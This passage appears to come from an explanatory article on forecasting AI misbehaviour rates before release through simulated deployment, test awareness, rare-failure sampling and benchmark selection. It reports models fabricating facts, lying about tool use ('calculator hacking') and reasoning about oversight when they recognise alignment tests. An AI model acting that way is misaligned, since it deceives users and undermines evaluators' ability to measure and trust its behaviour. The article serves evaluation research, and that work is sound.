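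For hateful content, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had failed on 11.7%, 15.9% and 2.1% of the selected prompts, and their failure rates in use were 11.4, 38.0 and 17.8 per 100,000. These figures give an α of about 0.16, so doubling the failure rate on the prompts raises the forecast by only 12%. Putting GPT-5.4's failure rate into the formula gives a forecast of about 19 per 100,000, close to the typical rate of the earlier models. Nearly all the information in this forecast comes from past deployments rather than the selected prompts.

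The comparison is therefore between a uniform sample and a selected sample that the researchers had already calibrated against real use. Calibration makes the selected prompts a better predictor than their raw scores would be, but a line fitted to three points is unreliable. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts about non-violent crime, a lower failure rate than any earlier result. Extending the line to zero gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. A more cautious conversion might have avoided this error.

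The next table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, all per 100,000 replies. The selected prompts did not cover the last three categories.

| Category | Rate in use | Simulation | Selected prompts, converted | GPT-5.2's rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
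| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | – | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |

The simulation gave the better forecast in 6 of the 9 categories that both methods covered. According to a statistical test, an average advantage this large would have a 4.7% probability if neither method were better. But the researchers found and fixed an error in the conversion after seeing the outcomes. Before the fix, the simulation had given the better forecast in 8 of the 9 categories. The researchers therefore do not treat the final result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

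### Assuming that nothing changes

A forecast can be made with much less computation by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation did better than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how improbable the observed number of cases would be if the forecast were true, so errors in common behaviours tend to count most. The simulation underestimated the rate of fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5, and it would have had the better average without that category. Another category, lying about tools, helped its average almost as much as fabricated facts hurt it. The rate of lying about tools had tripled since GPT-5.2, and the simulation's estimate was close to the new rate.

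Williams and colleagues also report that the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least 1.5 times, and in 3 of the other 9. Splitting the categories this way favours the simulation, because the error of a no-change forecast equals the size of the change. The categories with large changes are therefore the ones where that forecast did worst, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be.

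OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a modest median error of 1.5-fold, so if the forecast was 10 cases, the real number would typically be about 7 or 15. The same announcement warns that the worst errors can be about ten times larger, which makes it hard to know whether a large predicted increase is real. GPT-5.4's worst error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulated rate was 21 times too low, compared with only about 3 times too low for GPT-5.2.

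### Errors from the test environment

The 21-fold error could have arisen because people asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or because GPT-5.4 behaved differently in the simulation than in ChatGPT. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

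forecast / real rate = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / real rate)

The first factor compares two simulations that differ only in their conversations. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same mix of conversations, so it measures how closely the simulation reproduces ChatGPT. The two factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

Most of the largest errors came from the second factor, the imperfect copy of the environment. With a perfect copy, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8. With the same imperfect copy, even a perfectly representative sample of GPT-5.4's own conversations would have given a rate at least 8 times too low.

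This corresponds to the additional term in the earlier formula for selection bias, which covers differences in accuracy between the test and deployment versions of the same condition. Collecting more conversations or improving the weights cannot remove it. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem, because their results depend on web pages and files that change.

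The software around a model can change its behaviour even when the simulation has no errors. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, give the example of two medical assistants built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction directly, and the other first has to ask about the patient's allergies and medication. Testing the model alone can't reveal this difference. The forecasts in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 also leave out the other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expects lower rates of disallowed content in the actual product than it forecasts.

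The mix of conversations mattered little here partly because the models were closely related and released only a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming it will matter as little after a major change in a model's capabilities. They also found that a typical category's rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. Sampling over a long period captures a wider variety of weeks, but a short, recent sample is probably closer to the conversations the next model will have. They chose the long period and later concluded that the short one might have been better.

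### Simulating tools for coding agents

Agents that edit code are especially hard to test this way, since a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls and an unreleased model could damage live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the results of the tool calls. They tested this method on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff.

The researchers then used a third model to distinguish real task records from simulated ones. With a basic simulator, it mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate of guessing, when the simulator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only network access. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real tasks. The researchers had adjusted the simulator over several rounds to fool this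 model, so another judge might still find differences.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The simulation did not measure the rate of misbehaviour in actual use.

### A large public sample from the wrong years

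Outside researchers can't draw from OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues also tried a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, which people shared in exchange for free access to the models. The team drew 100,000 conversations at random, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply, and compared the results with each model's real rates.

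The average error with WildChat was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT conversations. Sample size explains little of the larger error for most behaviours. If the true rate is 25 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 contains about 25 cases with a standard deviation of 5, so sampling error typically changes the estimate by a factor of only about 1.2. A larger WildChat sample would mainly improve estimates for the rarest behaviours.

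The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because the ChatGPT samples were also roughly twice as large. WildChat was still useful for predicting which of two models would have the lower rate of a misbehaviour. Predictions from it were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report errors about 37 times larger in six categories linked to agentic work, including fabricated facts and lying about tools, than in the other categories. Few of the sampled WildChat conversations involved tools or long tasks. About two-thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

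That figure is hard to reconcile with another in the same article, an average error of 3.6-fold over eight categories that include these six. The two figures cannot both be correct if the researchers averaged the errors in the same way, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size. GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking was an exception, as it was similar on WildChat and in use.

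As in the rebuilt image tests, model rankings carried over from one test to another better than rates did. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and a language model judged the replies. Eleven of these models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The two tests ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, although one used everyday chats and the other used deliberately unusual scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may mostly detect common faults, such as invented facts, in which case the agreement would not extend to rare and dangerous behaviour.

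### Models that recognise a test

A test can contain the same mix of requests as public use and still give a biased score if the model recognises it as a test. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 2% of certain requests in public use, but never to prompts it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the test prompts, the measured rate will be 0.2%.

Williams and colleagues measured such recognition in GPT-5.2. The alignment tests in the table check for scheming and for cheating on tasks, and the capability tests check skills such as mathematics and programming.

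| | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62% and 76% | 0.8% to 29% |

The first row probably overstates the problem. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each finished conversation, mainly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions, and a model that recognises a mathematics exam may still solve it in the usual way. The other two rows concern the model's thoughts while it worked, and in the alignment tests these were also more likely to affect its decisions.

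OpenAI states elsewhere that awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluation results. The table shows that replayed conversations mostly avoid this problem, but not how much such awareness changes a score. GPT-5.2 mentioned tests even less often in the simulation than in real use. A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because tool errors make the model suspicious and may be more common in real use than in a simulation without realistic tools.

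### Failures too rare for a uniform sample

Uniform sampling works poorly for rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 1 million has about a 90% chance of missing it. An evaluator would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures every day. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages.

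Searching for unknown kinds of misbehaviour requires even more cases. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, searching 700,000 conversations should reveal any kind that occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. The search found no new kinds in GPT-5.4. The main evidence that it works is that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was common, so this is weaker evidence that the search can find rare ones.

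This is the argument for deliberately unrepresentative tests. An evaluator who suspects a dangerous failure can write prompts designed to provoke it, or have experts attack the model. Kaur shows how to calculate how much a failed attack lowers the odds that a model is unsafe. Suppose a campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, those odds fall by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or nine. An evaluator using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless replies to shift the odds as much from a harm rate of 0.1% toward one of 0.05%.

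An attack that nearly always succeeds may provide little evidence about whether a model is safe. If it worked on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, to use Kaur's illustrative percentages, a failure would lower the odds that a model is unsafe by only a third. Measuring the 90% figure requires a model already known to be unsafe. A campaign in which each prompt depends on the last reply counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

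The better kind of test depends partly on how much harm a single failure does. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi welcomed OpenAI's greater use of real traffic, arguing that it matters little if someone can trick a model into a hateful remark as long as this is rare in practice. That argument doesn't apply to failures that could be catastrophic the first time they happen.

An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by oversampling rare cases and then weighting them, as described earlier. Williams and colleagues propose this for future simulations but note that this method can't reveal failures that no past conversation would trigger, such as those that depend on a new tool.

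*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes a set of about 19,500 test questions whose target mix of difficulty levels combines the observed mix, weighted at 70%, with an equal spread over all levels, weighted at 30%. Applied to the four conditions from the earlier example, this rule would give shares of 35.5%, 28.5%, 21.5% and 14.5%. The plain average would be 1.8 points too low, compared with 6 points for equal shares, and the rarest condition would still get extra examples. The observed mix in that project came from existing benchmarks, so it may not match the mix of tasks in real workplaces.

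### How far attack prompts are from ordinary use

In the comparison described earlier, Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resembled one another much more than they resembled real chatbot queries. On two other distance measures, the two collections were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the queries (0.014 to 0.020), so combining them doesn't produce a sample of ordinary use.

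Kaur cautions that the prompts may still resemble real attacks. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none, and considers building one more urgent than adding prompts to the existing tests.

### How benchmark builders choose their questions

Most language-model benchmarks are not random samples of any population. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and recorded how their creators chose the questions. Many creators used more than one method.

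| Method | Used at least in part | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define a range of tasks and pick questions deliberately | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: keep questions that meet set rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: use data that is easy to get | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random: define a range of tasks and draw from it at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The 39.3% figure is the sum of the 12.3% that relied on convenience alone and the 27.0% that used it in part. Elsewhere the review gives 27.0% as the total, so the true figure is uncertain. The classifications also involve judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

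Even the 17.1% are random samples only of the range that their creators defined, which may differ from what users ask. Bean and colleagues use the AIME mathematics competition to show how convenience sampling can mislead. The AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark built from them would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with error bars or statistical tests for comparing results, and those would not have covered this kind of error.

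Starting from real conversations doesn't guarantee a representative test either. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two models, and Arena-Hard, which uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena. They checked each for eight features of real interaction, such as conversations with several turns. Chatbot Arena had four at least in part, and Arena-Hard had one. OpenAI's selected prompts also came from real traffic, but the selection made them unrepresentative.

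Benchmarks can also cover a broad skill very unevenly. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for about 70,000 questions from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. In searches for questions about writing a function in Python, a language model judged 87% of the results relevant. The share was 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. These are shares of the search results, not of all 70,000 questions, but a simpler word-based search showed the same pattern. A company that wants a model to write Go could therefore find thousands of programming questions in public benchmarks but very few that test Go.
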